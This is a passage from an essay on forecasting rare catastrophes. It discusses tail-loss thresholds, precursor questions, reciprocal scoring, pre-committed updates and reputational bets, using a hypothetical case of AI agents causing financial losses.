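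Their main counter-argument is that precaution also requires probabilities. Anyone can invent a story in which a new technology destroys the world, and a government that acted on every such story would have to ban everything from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. It has to judge which stories are likely enough to take seriously. They also ask what a US president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more willing to act if the briefers had a proven forecasting record.

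In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues answered that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the event. If α is 0.5, for example, halving the probability quadruples the corresponding loss. They say α is well below 1 for pandemics and wars. They also doubt that decision-makers could use a more precise probability, and ask what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%.

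That example is weaker than the president's, since a rise from 1% to 10% could justify far more preparation than a rise from 15% to 17%. But Taleb is right that a good record on likely political events is poor evidence of skill at estimating extreme losses, and his opponents hardly dispute it. A forecaster can still be right to give the invented yes-or-no question 22%, but an insurer would also have to know how large the losses might be before setting a price.

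Asking about several thresholds helps. Suppose forecasters give 22% for a loss above $100 million, 2.2% for $1 billion and 0.22% for $10 billion, so that α is 1. Losses between $100 million and $1 billion then contribute about $51 million to the expected loss, as does each further tenfold range up to the ceiling. If the ceiling is $1 trillion, the total is about $200 million, and three quarters of it comes from losses above $1 billion. But the higher the threshold, the longer it takes to check the forecast.

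### Precursor questions

Disasters are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored regularly, so an organiser can ask about precursors, which happen often enough to give forecasters regular feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes groups of early-warning questions. Each question should be closely related to the long-run danger but not to the others in its group, so that every answer adds new information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, but says extending the method to long-range questions is still an open problem.

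In the running example, the forecaster expected 40 precursors a year and thought 1 in 500 would escalate. If the next year brings 42 precursors and no disaster, that supports her first number but gives almost no evidence about the second. The chance of no disaster among 42 precursors is 66% if 1 in 100 escalates and 98% if 1 in 2,500 does. Precursor questions can show who understands how often agents misbehave, how quickly companies adopt them, and how well monitors work, but not whether the organiser chose the right precursors.

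### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues also recommend reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. The organiser randomly divides forecasters with good records into two teams. Members of each team predict the other team's median answer to a question such as the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years. If one team's median is 4%, members of the other team who predicted 4% get the best score. Forecasters get their scores within days, and the method also works for questions that nobody could ever settle, such as which safety policy would reduce a risk most.

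Forecasters are meant to work out the best answer, assuming that careful people on the other team will reach it too. But they can win with less effort. If everyone expects everyone else to write 5% without thinking, writing 5% is the best reply. The teams could also agree on an answer in advance. Karger and colleagues discuss rules to make such strategies impractical or unattractive, and suggest "shadowing", in which forecasters answer a question about the world and then predict the other team's answer to it. Once some of the questions about the world resolve, the organiser can check whether people who predicted the other team well also predicted events well. Earlier work by Karger found that the two kinds of accuracy were highly correlated, at least over short periods.

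Reciprocal scoring can reduce careless errors and reward people for studying a question they would otherwise never get feedback on, but it can't detect a mistake that both teams share. In 2022, someone who predicted that superforecasters would give a 2.3% chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have earned a perfect reciprocal score. The event happened three years later. In forecasts of extinction, a shared mistake could last indefinitely because no outcome will correct the teams. Karger and colleagues call the method a "silver standard" for this reason, and would trust it only where it proves useful against harder evidence.

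### Updates written in advance

A forecaster can also write down, before the evidence arrives, how it will change her mind. In January 2027 she might state that she will raise her 22% to 30% if recorded precursors double during the year, and lower it to 20% if they don't. (These figures are invented.) Since her current forecast must equal the average of her possible future ones, she must think that doubling has a 20% chance:

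0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%

If she thinks that doubling has a 50% chance, the average is 25%, and she should already be forecasting 25%. Readers can check this without waiting for any event. At the end of the year, they can also see whether she made the change she promised, but not whether 30% was the right response, because that depends on the unmeasured link between precursors and disasters.

Written commitments are most useful between people who disagree. Tetlock and colleagues observe that believers and sceptics about long-range forecasting can each explain away almost any result, because neither side has said how much it would change their minds. They propose that rival groups negotiate bets on their reputations beforehand. Suppose the worried group gives a 40% chance, and the sceptical group 5%, that an agent will cause a $10 million loss within a year. If the loss occurs, the evidence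 favours the worried group by a factor of eight. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptics by 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6, which is more than they would gain from a decade without a disaster.

Those factors apply to the disagreement about disasters only if each group's forecast for the smaller loss follows from its view of the larger risk. A sceptic may give the smaller loss a 5% chance because she thinks companies will adopt agents slowly, and put the risk of disaster at 0.4% because she expects banks to reverse large payments in time. If the $10 million loss happens, she was wrong about adoption but may still be right about the banks. The groups should therefore write down their reasons with the bet and agree which reasons each possible result would count against.
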